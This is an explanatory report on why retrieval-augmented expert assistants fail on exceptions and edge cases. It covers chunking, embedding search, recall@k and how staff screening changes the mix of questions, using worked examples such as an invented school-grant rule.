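# Why retrieval-augmented expert assistants fail on edge cases and exceptions, and how to measure that failure before deployment

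## How a retrieval-augmented assistant answers, and what makes a question exceptional

A retrieval-augmented assistant answers questions from a chosen set of documents. It searches the documents for relevant passages, and a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) writes an answer from those passages. Researchers introduced the technique in 2020 as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Organisations use it because a language model's training data rarely includes their internal guidance and may predate the current version of published rules. The technique also lets the assistant show its sources.

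Many of these assistants serve professional staff. myndrws (2025), a developer on one such project, describes an assistant for professional economists that searches guidance documents and impact assessments, then shows the user the passages it found and their sources. Such staff often know the answers to common questions, so they may use the assistant mostly for less common ones. Many of those involve an exception, an unusual combination of facts, or a point that the guidance does not settle. An assistant can therefore score well on typical questions and still do badly on the ones its users ask.

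### From documents to passages

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into an indexing process, which usually runs in advance, and a query process, which runs each time someone asks a question. Indexing begins with the knowledge base, the documents the assistant may search. Software splits each document into passages, which developers usually call chunks. Developers measure a chunk's length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

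Passage length varies widely between systems. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a reference system on common industry patterns, with passages of 128 tokens. Neighbouring passages shared 25 tokens, so that text at a cut had some chance of appearing whole in one passage. OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, gives a default of 800 tokens with an overlap of 400. Other teams split at headings, as the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) does for its public assistant. The GDS transparency record *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025) reports that this produced roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 web pages.

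Every passage length has drawbacks. If passages are very short, some questions have no single passage that answers them, as Barnett and colleagues point out, while long passages bring in irrelevant text. Splitting a document can also separate a statement from the words that explain it. Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer began "In addition, the country faces the Pacific Ocean" and never named the Philippines, so the search ranked it too low to use. GDS keeps some of this context by sending the model each passage with a description of its page and the headings above it, according to its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

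### Ranking passages by similarity

A second, usually smaller model then turns each passage into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the passage's meaning. Texts with similar meanings should receive vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector as well, and the system compares the two. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p:

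cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so only direction affects the score. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If q is (3, 4) and p is (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would score 0.

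OpenAI illustrates the benefit with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" scores 0% on a keyword measure but 65% on cosine similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords and 28% on cosine similarity.

The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the k highest, a step known as top-k retrieval. Leung and colleagues set k to 8 for their main dataset and passed the best five to the model; OpenAI's file search tool passes up to 20 by default. The model receives no passages below the cutoff. The score measures how close a passage is in meaning to the question, not whether the passage governs the case. A passage with the general rule and a passage with the exception are often about the same subject, so they compete for the same few places.

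In the last step, the system puts the question, the selected passages and a set of instructions into one prompt, and the model writes the answer. Leung and colleagues instructed the model to answer from the passages, cite them, and state when the answer was unknown. GDS restricts the model to published government guidance and has it give a partial answer where that guidance is incomplete. Citations help the reader check an answer, but a link to the page with the general rule can accompany a wrong answer as well as a right one.

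### Keyword search, re-ranking and repeated search

Most working systems add to this basic design. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic search, which uses embeddings, from lexical or keyword search, which matches words. Keyword search suits form numbers and defined terms, where the exact wording matters. Hybrid search runs both and merges the two rankings.

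In re-ranking, another model compares each retrieved passage with the question and reorders the passages before the final selection. It can only promote passages that the first search returned. GDS also weights document types differently so that current and relevant guidance ranks higher.

A larger change is to let the language model run the search. Such a system, called an agent, writes a query, examines the results, and searches again with different words until it has enough. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a single search using the same embedding model. The agent scored 8.7 points higher on average, on a 100-point scale that rewards placing the most relevant documents near the top of the first ten. The gain was about 4.9 points on a benchmark of business documents and 12.5 on one that demands more reasoning, so the smaller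 figure is probably the better estimate for staff guidance. The agent averaged 107.4 seconds per query, against 0.67 for the single search, and used some 764,000 tokens of input.

Sen and colleagues tested agents on 116 questions about long conversation histories. When search results went straight into the model's input, keyword search did better than semantic search in every pairing of model and agent software. When the software wrote the results to a file for the model to open, semantic search did better in five of ten pairings. The choice of software mattered about as much as the search method. With direct keyword results, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.1% of questions correctly in one program and 76.7% in another. Findings about keyword search or agents in general may therefore not apply to a particular assistant.

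### Five kinds of question

Discussions of hard questions tend to run together several properties that need separate treatment. An invented rule about a school grant helps to keep them apart:

> Schools must apply for the grant by 31 March. Schools opened since 1 January may apply until 30 June, unless they belong to a trust that already claims.

A trust here is a body that runs several schools. The first sentence is the general rule. The later deadline for new schools is an exception, a provision that removes some cases from a general rule and gives them a different outcome. The clause about trusts is a counter-exception, which removes some cases from the exception, so the deadline for new schools in claiming trusts is again 31 March.

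**Rare questions** are questions that people seldom ask. Researchers often use a related measure. *RPDR* (2026), for example, defines a "long-tail" question as one whose subject appears less often than a set threshold. Both definitions concern only frequency. The grants team might be asked just once a year whether a school may submit the form in Welsh, but the question is easy to answer if one sentence of the guidance permits it.

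**Difficult questions** are those that systems tend to get wrong. In *LiveRAG*, Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of 895 questions from the scores of competing systems. Their method comes from educational testing, where the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a candidate's skill and the difficulty of the item. Questions were harder when they needed two documents or were worded differently from the documents. Questions in the style of an expert were slightly easier than those in the style of a novice, probably because technical terms help the search. These results are tentative, since most differences between question categories were not statistically significant and every competing system used the same language model. For the grant, "Which of our four schools would receive more under this year's rates than last year's?" could be difficult because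 it needs two tables and some arithmetic, even though it involves no exception.

An **exception question** is one whose correct answer depends on applying an exception or counter-exception, however often people ask it. "We opened in February. Can we still apply in May?" is an exception question, and in a year with many new schools it could be the one the grants team receives most. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) discusses a real example from tax law, section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code. Under this section, people who sell their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, but a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples who file jointly. Married home-sellers are common, yet the right limit for them depends on an exception.

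**Edge cases** lie at the boundary of a rule, or combine facts that its drafters did not plan for. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said rules have a settled core of meaning and a surrounding penumbra where people dispute it. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) gives the well-known example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but becomes doubtful for bicycles, roller skates and baby strollers. The grant rule has a penumbra too. If two long-established schools merge in February and reopen under a new name, whether the merged school has "opened since 1 January" is a matter of interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) summarises Hart's view that a judge facing true ambiguity must make "a fresh choice between open alternatives". An assistant for grants staff normally lacks a judge's authority to make that choice.

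**Unanswerable questions** are those that the knowledge base cannot settle. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) lists six types of request that a system should not simply answer. Two matter most for staff guidance. An out-of-database request is relevant but has no answer in the documents, such as "How many days after approval does the grant arrive?" when no document covers payment times. An underspecified request leaves out a fact that the answer needs, such as the paper's example "Is a pet allowed?" with no location given. "Can my school apply in May?" is also underspecified if the user omits the opening date. In that case the documents contain the rule, and the assistant should ask for the date.

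The five categories overlap. The merger question, for example, is an edge case, and it is also unanswerable unless another document covers mergers. Rarity depends on what users ask and difficulty depends on how systems perform, so a team needs usage records or test results to measure them. Exceptions, however, are stated in the guidance, so a team can list them by reading it before the assistant has any users.

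### Two new schools on 15 May

Ashgrove and Birchwood are two invented schools that opened on 1 February and applied for the grant on 15 May. Ashgrove belongs to a trust that already claims the grant, and Birchwood does not.

Under the general rule, both schools are late. The exception extends the deadline for new schools to 30 June, which would put both in time. The counter-exception returns Ashgrove's deadline to 31 March but doesn't affect Birchwood, so Ashgrove is late and Birchwood is in time. An assistant that stops partway through the rule gives a different pair of answers.

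| Clauses applied | Ashgrove (trust already claims) | Birchwood (no claiming trust) |
|---|---|---|
| General rule only | Too late: right, by accident | Too late: wrong |
| General rule and exception | In time: wrong | In time: right |
| All three clauses | Too late: right | In time: right |

An assistant that ignores both later clauses still gets Ashgrove right, because the counter-exception restores the outcome of the general rule. It would get full marks on a test made up of schools like Ashgrove, but it would get Birchwood wrong. Testing both schools also detects an assistant that applies the exception but overlooks the clause about trusts, since it would get Birchwood right and Ashgrove wrong.

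Logicians call such rules defeasible, meaning that a further fact can overturn a conclusion that was correct on the facts so far. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) measures their structure by depth: 0 for a rule without exceptions, 1 for a direct exception, and 2 or more where exceptions have their own exceptions. The grant rule has depth 2. It can be rewritten without "unless": the deadline is 30 June if the school is new and its trust does not already claim, and 31 March in all other cases. In that form, anyone applying the general rule has to check both conditions first.

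Official texts rarely take that form. Merigoux and colleagues observe that statutes routinely state the general case first and the special cases later, so a reader who stops early can miss a crucial limitation. In section 121, a paragraph well after the main rule cancels the whole exclusion for a seller who has already used it on another sale in the previous two years. *CUTECat* (2024) adds that exceptions are commonly spread over several articles of law. A person can read the whole document, but in the basic design the assistant works from a handful of passages, which must include the clause that decides the case.

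### Where an answer can fail

Suppose the assistant tells Birchwood that it has missed the deadline. This could be a retrieval miss, in which the search did not give the model the passage with the exception. It could also be a dropped exception, in which the model had the passage but answered from the general rule anyway. Or there could be no passage that settles the question, as with the merged school, and the assistant answered when it should have abstained, meaning declined to answer all or part of the question. The user may see the same confident sentence about 31 March in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better search does not fix a dropped exception, and neither better search nor a better model can supply guidance that nobody has written.

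Several published taxonomies classify similar failures in more detail. Barnett and colleagues identified seven failure points from three case studies in research, education and biomedicine. Two of these, wrong format and wrong level of detail, concern presentation more than substance. Leung and colleagues group 16 error types by the stage that caused them: splitting, retrieval, re-ranking or answer generation. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates evidence that the search did not return from evidence that dropped out before the final prompt, which it calls a packing failure. For agents, *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes a misdirected search, such as one with an overly vague query, from a sensible search that did not return the evidence.

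| Taxonomy | Passage not found | Found but not applied | Passage does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Missed in the ranking; not in the final context | Not extracted; incomplete answer | Missing content |
| Leung and colleagues | Most splitting, retrieval and re-ranking errors | Misinterpretation; incomplete answer | Abstention failure, in part |
| *A Systems-Level Analysis* | Retrieval failure; packing failure | Generation failure | No separate category |
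| *Doctor-RAG* | Search error; retriever error | Reasoning error | No separate category |

Counts of errors by stage depend on how the errors are labelled and which system is tested. Leung and colleagues used an automatic method to sort 832 wrong answers from their reference system, and it attributed 28.7% to splitting, 31.5% to retrieval, 7.1% to re-ranking and 32.7% to generation. On the 377 errors that people also labelled, the method's choice of stage matched theirs only 57.8% of the time. People attributed about a quarter of those errors to generation, while the method attributed about a third. After the team changed how it split documents and passed more passages to the model, total errors fell to 534 and the share attributed to generation rose to 53.9%. The answers came from Llama-3-8B, which is small and old by current standards, so these percentages are a poor forecast for a new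 assistant.

The methods differ most when the guidance is missing. Leung and colleagues' procedure attributes an error to generation if it can't identify a passage that holds the answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule based on context recall, which is whether the retrieved passages contain what the answer needed, and faithfulness, which is whether those passages support the answer. Under this rule, low recall counts as a retrieval failure regardless of faithfulness. If the assistant invented an answer to the merger question, the first method would therefore probably attribute the error to the model and the second to the search, although the actual gap is in the guidance. A team can avoid this by first checking whether the knowledge base contains the necessary passage.

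The same rule could also mislabel a dropped exception. If recall is adequate and faithfulness is low, it attributes the error to generation. If both are adequate, it attributes the error to the reference answer or the automated judge and refers the case to a person. The rule correctly identified the cause of 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes. But the first sentence of the grant rule appears to support the statement that Birchwood's deadline was 31 March. A judge that checks the statement against that sentence alone could pass it as faithful, and the person reviewing the case would then start by suspecting a correct reference answer.

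## Which questions reach the assistant when staff already answer the common ones

How often these failures occur in practice depends partly on the question mix, meaning the proportion of each kind of question the assistant receives. Professional staff seldom ask about things they already know, so a team that tests its assistant on a representative sample of all the questions in its field may be testing the wrong mix.

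Organisations sorted questions this way long before language models. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), a work of economic theory, calls the practice "management by exception", in which less knowledgeable workers handle most problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. An "exception" here is any problem a worker cannot solve, whether or not it involves an exception to a rule. A retrieval-augmented assistant can take over some of the more knowledgeable colleague's role, including the hard questions that come with it.

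### The selection argument

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Staff answer most common questions themselves.
2. The remaining questions therefore include a larger share of exception questions.
3. The assistant errs more often on exception questions than on common ones.
4. Its error rate in use is therefore higher than its error rate on a sample of all questions.

For simplicity, the argument has only two kinds of question: exception questions, and common questions that the general rule settles. A real mix also includes edge cases and unanswerable questions, but the same formula works for any number of kinds:

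error rate in use = sum of (share of each kind × error rate on that kind)

As an invented example, suppose a team has 1,000 work questions, of which 900 are common and 100 involve an exception. The assistant answers 3% of the common questions and 40% of the exceptions incorrectly. Without it, staff can answer 90% of the common questions and 20% of the exceptions.

| | Common | Exception | Total |
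|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers if the assistant took them all | 27 | 40 | 67 (6.7%) |
| Questions staff handle themselves | 810 | 20 | 830 |
| Questions that reach the assistant | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Wrong answers in use | 2.7 | 32 | 34.7 (20.4%) |

Exceptions rise from 10% to 47% of the questions the assistant receives. Its error rate triples as a result, although it is no worse at either kind of question. Someone who relied on the test result would expect about one wrong answer in 15 and get one in five. The number of wrong answers still falls by almost half because the assistant answers far fewer questions.

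Staff receive one exception for every nine common questions. They pass on 80% of the exceptions but only 10% of the common questions, which multiplies the ratio of exceptions to common questions by eight. The assistant therefore receives eight exceptions for every nine common questions, so exceptions make up 47% of its questions.

### When the effect vanishes

With two kinds of question, the gap between the two error rates is a simple product:

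error in use − error on all questions = (exceptions' share in use − exceptions' share overall) × (error on exceptions − error on common questions)

In the example, the gap is 37.1 percentage points × 0.37, or 13.7 points. It disappears if staff pass on the same proportion of both kinds of question, or if the assistant is equally accurate on both. It reverses if staff mostly handle the exceptions themselves. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

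| Change to the example | Exceptions' share in use | Error on all questions | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 6.7% | 20.4% |
| Staff handle 50% of common questions | 15% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Staff handle 50% of both kinds | 10% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Staff handle 20% of common questions and 60% of exceptions | 5% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Assistant errs on 10% of exceptions | 47% | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Assistant errs on 3% of both kinds | 47% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
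| Exceptions are 1% of all questions | 7% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

The result depends heavily on the share of common questions that staff answer themselves. If they answer 50% instead of 90%, most of the effect disappears. Few organisations are likely to know this share before release, because nobody logs the questions that staff answer from memory.

### The Department for Education experiment

The UK's Department for Education (DfE) tried an assistant in a setting close to the one in the argument. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (dxw, 2026) describes the three-month experiment, which the digital agency dxw ran with DfE staff. A central team, whose members each have deep expertise in one subject, writes guidance on delivering policy and answers questions from regional officers, who are generalists. The experiment tested whether an assistant would help the central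 team answer accurately and faster.

In this arrangement, regional officers answer the questions they can, and the central experts may consult the assistant only when they don't remember an answer. In the worked example, 90 common questions and 80 exceptions would reach the experts. If the experts remembered the answers to half of the common questions and a quarter of the exceptions, the assistant would receive 45 common questions and 60 exceptions, and would answer 24% of them wrongly. But experts may know the exceptions as well as they know the general rules. They would then remember equal proportions of both, and the assistant would receive fewer questions, but in the same mix as the experts did.

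The team built two agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making assistants, and gave them a selected set of documents and intranet pages. In moderated sessions, officers commented on a prototype's answers to past queries. The team then improved the assistant and ran a two-week diary study, in which officers used it on new queries as they came in. Such queries are a better guide to the mix of questions the assistant will get in use than a sample of everything regional officers deal with, because officers have already answered the ones they could. As with Caddy, the Citizens Advice assistant for its advisers, a person gave the final answer.

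The team's final report reduced its advice on where an agent is likely to help to five questions:

- **Does the documentation answer the incoming questions?** An agent cannot exercise judgement, supply missing context or consult another team.
- **Is there a lot of documentation?** Agents do well at locating the right part of a long document, or of guidance that runs over several.
- **Is the documentation about one subject?** Answers seemed less useful when the sources covered many parts of a complex field.
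- **Do questions take some time to answer?** An agent saves no time on simple queries that generalists can answer from memory.
- **Are the users knowledgeable, and reasonably confident with AI?** They may have to reword queries for the agent, and they need to recognise inaccurate answers.

Together, these criteria favour questions whose answers are in the guidance but not in anyone's memory. Many questions about exceptions fit that description. The agents did poorly on questions that depended on local circumstances, although they helped experts who knew those circumstances find the relevant national guidance. dxw reports that in other cases the AI could not handle the national guidance in enough detail to be much help.

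The published account gives no accuracy figures and does not separate exceptions from other queries. It supports the view that staff gain little from an assistant on simple questions, but it does not show how large the selection effect is.

### Newcomers and common questions

Not everyone on a team knows the common answers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large US software company as it introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats and linked to internal technical documents. Access to it raised the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 36% for the least skilled fifth. The most skilled fifth saw no significant change in issues resolved per hour, and small declines in resolution rates and customer satisfaction.

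A team with many newcomers will therefore probably send its assistant more common questions. Suppose newcomers receive half of the 1,000 questions in the example, and can answer 40% of the common ones and 5% of the exceptions. The assistant would err on 8.5% of the questions newcomers send it and 20.4% of those their experienced colleagues send, or 11% overall. That average would overstate the error rate for newcomers and greatly understate it for experienced staff. Newcomers would also be less able to spot the assistant's errors.

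Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the time the assistant saved on common and rare topics. Half of all chats concerned two topics: payroll and taxes, and account access and management. The assistant shortened these chats by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare topics, between the 75th and 90th percentiles of rarity, by 14%, and the rarest tenth of chats by 11%. The savings probably peaked at moderately rare topics because workers already knew how to handle common problems and the system had too little training data on very rare ones. When it had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion. Among topics equally common overall, the assistant saved the most time on those the individual worker had seldom handled.

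This agrees with the DfE team's advice, but it is weak evidence about exceptions. The comparison measured time, not accuracy, and a rare topic such as an international tax treaty may not involve an exception. The assistant also offered suggestions unprompted, so workers did not choose which questions reached it. With that kind of tool, workers choose later, when they decide which suggestions to use, and on average they followed 38% of them.

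*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,229 sessions with a retrieval assistant that supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory in the US can choose to consult. The sessions began with 927 different questions, and the most common appeared 33 times, in under 3% of sessions. Basic questions still reached the assistant and caused trouble. Among questions with at least one answer that the researchers could not confirm as sound, the five most frequent groups concerned matters such as logging in, submitting jobs and network access. These logs are better evidence of how rare questions are than of how the assistant handles exceptions, because the users are not staff applying guidance and a question that appears once may be easy.

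The mix of questions in the logs also depends on how a team counts them. When Jiang and colleagues counted each distinct opening question once, questions about gaps in the documentation made up a larger share, because they recur less often than questions about the current state of the machines. To measure the error rate in use, a team needs to count repeats, since each one produces another answer that someone may act on. Counting each question once is more useful for deciding which pages to write.

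### Exceptions that staff keep or never notice

Staff who handle the common questions do not necessarily pass the exceptions on to the assistant. People who do not know that an exception exists have no reason to look it up. An officer who remembers the 31 March deadline, but not the later one for new schools, may tell Birchwood without checking that it is too late. That question counts as handled by staff in the arithmetic, even though the answer was wrong. If this happens often, the assistant receives fewer exceptions and has a lower error rate, while the organisation still gives wrong answers.

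Staff who answer the new-schools question every week soon remember the June deadline and no longer need the assistant for it. The selection argument applies best to exceptions that staff know or suspect exist but cannot recall in detail.

*The Turing Valley* (2024), an economic theory paper, offers another counter-case. In the standard models of workers and experts, the expert can solve everything the worker can, and more. This paper assumes that people and machines each know things the other does not, so screening by one can improve the mix of problems that reaches the other. For example, staff might handle exceptions that depend on local facts themselves and use the assistant for exceptions that are hard to find in long documents. If the assistant is good at finding such passages, its error rate could be lower on the exceptions it receives than on exceptions in general.

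### How the mix changes after release

A new assistant changes what people know and what they ask. At the software company, workers with more than a year's experience at first followed 30% of the suggestions, while those with under three months followed 37%. Five months later, both groups followed a similar, higher share. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when technical faults stopped the suggestions, workers who had used the assistant for several months still handled chats faster than they had before its introduction. This suggests that they had learned from it, though the estimates are noisy because such faults were rare. If staff learn the common answers from a guidance assistant in the same way, they will stop asking those questions, and its error rate will rise even though the system has not changed.

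Hiring could shift the mix of questions back toward common ones. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm in which workers handle routine problems and refer the rest to experts. When the firm uses AI to replace or speed up the experts' help, referring a problem becomes cheaper, so the firm can hire workers who know less. This result is theoretical, but if it holds in real firms, less knowledgeable staff would send the assistant more common questions. In the worked example, if staff handled 60% of common questions instead of 90%, the assistant's error rate would fall from 20.4% to 9.7%, which would look like an improvement to a team that monitors only that rate. But the assistant's wrong answers would increase from about 35 to 43 for every 1,000 questions that arise, including those staff answer.

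### The spectrum effect

So far the arithmetic has changed the share of each kind of question but kept the error rate on each kind fixed. Experience with medical tests suggests that those rates can change too. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe how a test's performance varies between groups of patients. A test's sensitivity is the proportion of people with a disease whom it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the proportion of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Both can change between settings because tests most often misclassify people close to the cut-off for a diagnosis, and some settings have more such people than others.

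In their hypothetical example, a doctor finds two studies of the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients, and reported 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The second tested the general population and reported 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's patients with relevant symptoms have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first study's figures, but only 50% on the second's. The first study had few borderline patients, so the test looked better than it would in the doctor's practice.

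Staff may create a similar difference by answering the easier exceptions themselves, and the common questions they pass on may also be the harder ones. Suppose the assistant errs on 45% of the exceptions it receives, instead of 40%, and on 6% of the common questions, instead of 3%. With the same mix as before, its error rate in use would be 24.4%, not 20.4%. A team would therefore underestimate the error rate even if it weighted its test results by the correct shares of exceptions and common questions.

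The size of this effect is uncertain. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with how common the disease was in only about a third of the meta-analyses. Their main recommendation, to evaluate a test on the population that will use it, also applies to written answers, though the medical figures do not. Jiang and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own results. Their tool for diagnosing faulty answers agreed with experts on 123 of 150 answers, but they do not extend that rate to the other 2,024 because they had not drawn the 150 uniformly from the logs.

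### When the chatbot goes first

Many services use the reverse arrangement, in which a chatbot or website handles every question first and staff receive the remainder, which is a harder mix. Because the chatbot receives all the questions, a representative sample of them is a fair test of it.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) indicates how much a first stage can change the mix of questions. It covers Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Many programmers now take their simple questions to ChatGPT and similar tools instead. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions about the programming language Python fell from about 33% of those on the site to 7%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The odds that a question was advanced therefore rose by a factor of between six and seven, not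 far below the eightfold change in the worked example. These are shares of a shrinking total, an AI model graded the difficulty, and an advanced question is not necessarily an exception question. Even so, the results make a large shift in the mix more plausible.

Figures from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, are harder to interpret. The National Audit Office's *HMRC customer service* (2024) records that the average call to an adviser took 13 minutes 48 seconds in 2022–23, 21% longer than in 2019–20. Advisers also answered 22% fewer calls, according to the BBC's *People face 23-minute wait for HMRC helplines*, which notes that HMRC had been steering simple queries to its website. That would leave advisers with harder questions, which could explain the longer calls. But the Jersey Evening Post lists falling efficiency as another possible cause, so longer calls alone don't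 show that the questions became harder.

Some organisations combine the two arrangements. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, customers first talk to a chatbot, and those it cannot help can move to a human agent. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba gave randomly chosen human agents a second AI assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. This assistant handles queries the chatbot did not resolve, so a sample of all customer queries would misrepresent the mix it receives, even if the agents used it for every chat. On average it made service faster and raised customer ratings, but had no significant effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. Among the agents with the highest previous ratings, ratings fell and repeat contacts increased. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted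 these agents' way of working, since they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Quality can therefore fall among the best staff for reasons other than harder questions.

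## Why search misses the passage that contains the exception

The selection argument depends on its third step, that the assistant errs more often on exception questions than on common ones. Search is one possible cause of that difference, since a model can't apply an exception from the guidance if the search doesn't retrieve it. Exceptions are often worded differently from the question or stored apart from the rule they modify, and some apply only from a certain date. Published tests show that each of these problems can make a search miss the exception, but also that retrieval can help a great deal on rare cases.

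### Measuring a search with recall@k

Researchers usually measure retrieval misses with recall@k. For one question, this is the share of the necessary passages that appear among the first k results. For a set of questions, it is the average of those shares:

recall@k = average over questions of (necessary passages in the first k results ÷ all necessary passages)

Suppose the grant guidance puts the general rule, the exception and the counter-exception in three separate passages, and a team tests two questions. The first, "When is the deadline for a school that opened in 2010?", requires only the general rule, which the search ranks first. The second, "We opened in February. Can we still apply in May?", requires the exception, which the search ranks third, and the counter-exception, which it ranks seventh.

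| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established school (one passage needed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New school (two passages needed) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall@k | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Although recall@5 is 0.75, a model that reads only the top five passages would miss the clause about trusts and get Ashgrove wrong. For exception questions, it is therefore worth counting how often search retrieves *all* the necessary passages, which it does for half the questions at k = 5.

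Many tests have only one correct passage or document per question. In that case, recall@k is the percentage of questions for which the correct one appears in the first k results.

### Different words for the same thing

An officer who asks "Has Birchwood missed the grant deadline?" is using the words of the general rule. The guidance might phrase the exception as "Institutions established in the current calendar year may submit until 30 June", which shares almost no words with the question. Embeddings can match "institutions established" with "new schools", but the officer hasn't mentioned that Birchwood is new.

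In *LEXPATH*, Liu, Zhuge and Chen (2026) tested methods of finding the article of law that answers a question, using three Chinese collections and one Japanese one. In one failure, the question was about the meaning of "serious circumstances", but the top keyword results mentioned the Food Safety Law and missed that phrase. In another, embedding search gave too little weight to the word "suspend" and confused it with "terminate", which is close in meaning but legally different.

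Results depended heavily on where the questions came from. The highest recall@5 for an off-the-shelf embedding model was 47.5% on questions from the public and 73.3% on questions from a training manual for market regulators. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher scores partly to the manual's more explicit, professional wording and partly to most of its questions having only one correct article. This is encouraging for staff assistants, whose users tend to know the official terms. But none of the four collections has separate scores for exceptions, so the figures describe legal search in general.

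Exceptions also depend on words such as "unless" and "does not apply", which change a sentence's meaning but not its topic. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) covers a similar problem in biomedicine, where a search must find evidence that contradicts a claim as well as evidence that supports it. A simple system without a negation filter scored 0.109 out of 1 at finding contradictory evidence. With one, embedding search scored 0.766 and keyword search 0.750. A more elaborate system of penalties scored 0.023.

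Penalties can also lower the ranking of passages that contain exceptions. *E-SENS* (2026) describes a method that lowers the score of documents about whatever a question excludes. The method cannot distinguish a document mainly about the excluded topic from a valid answer that mentions it in passing. Guidance often names the included and excluded groups in the same sentence, as the grant rule does. If an officer asks about new schools outside a claiming trust, the penalty could lower the ranking of the sentence that gives those schools' deadline because it also mentions claiming trusts.

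### The limits of a single vector

Most embedding searches represent each passage with one vector, however many points the passage covers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that this restricts which sets of passages a search can return. Suppose there are n passages, and every possible set of k passages must be the top result for some query. Suppose also that the chosen passages must outscore all the others by at least 2γ, where γ is a fixed margin. The number of entries in each vector, d, must then satisfy:

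(number of ways to choose k passages from n) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof shows that two different sets of passages need query vectors at least 2γ apart, and that only a limited number of vectors can be that far apart in d dimensions. For a million passages and a γ of 0.1, the minimum d is 12 for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so this bound is not a serious obstacle for an assistant that retrieves five or ten passages, which also does not need every possible combination.

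Trained models fall well short of what the bound allows. Weller and colleagues made a test set called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Each question had two correct profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall@100, while BM25, a standard keyword method, was almost perfect. But when the researchers replaced the items in a 46-profile version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models.

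LIMIT is a deliberate stress test, and Weller and colleagues cannot predict which real combinations will fail. But the profiles resemble some guidance because the fact that answers the question is one detail among many. If a long passage covers eligibility, forms and payment dates, its vector may barely reflect a single clause about new schools.

### Exceptions stored apart from their rules

If a split falls right after the general rule, the next passage begins "Schools opened since 1 January may apply until 30 June" and never names the grant. Overlap between passages reduces this risk. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of overlap in a search of medical case reports, using passages of 512 tokens. Without overlap, the best embedding model ranked the correct report first for 50.5% of questions. When each passage began 128 tokens after the previous one,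 so that neighbours shared three-quarters of their text, the figure was 64.3%. Some of the gain may come from having four times as many passages to match.

Overlap can't help when the exception is in another section or document. The guidance might have an annex that reads "The deadline in paragraph 2 does not apply to the institutions in list B". That sentence doesn't mention schools, grants or March, so a search is unlikely to return it for a question about any of them.

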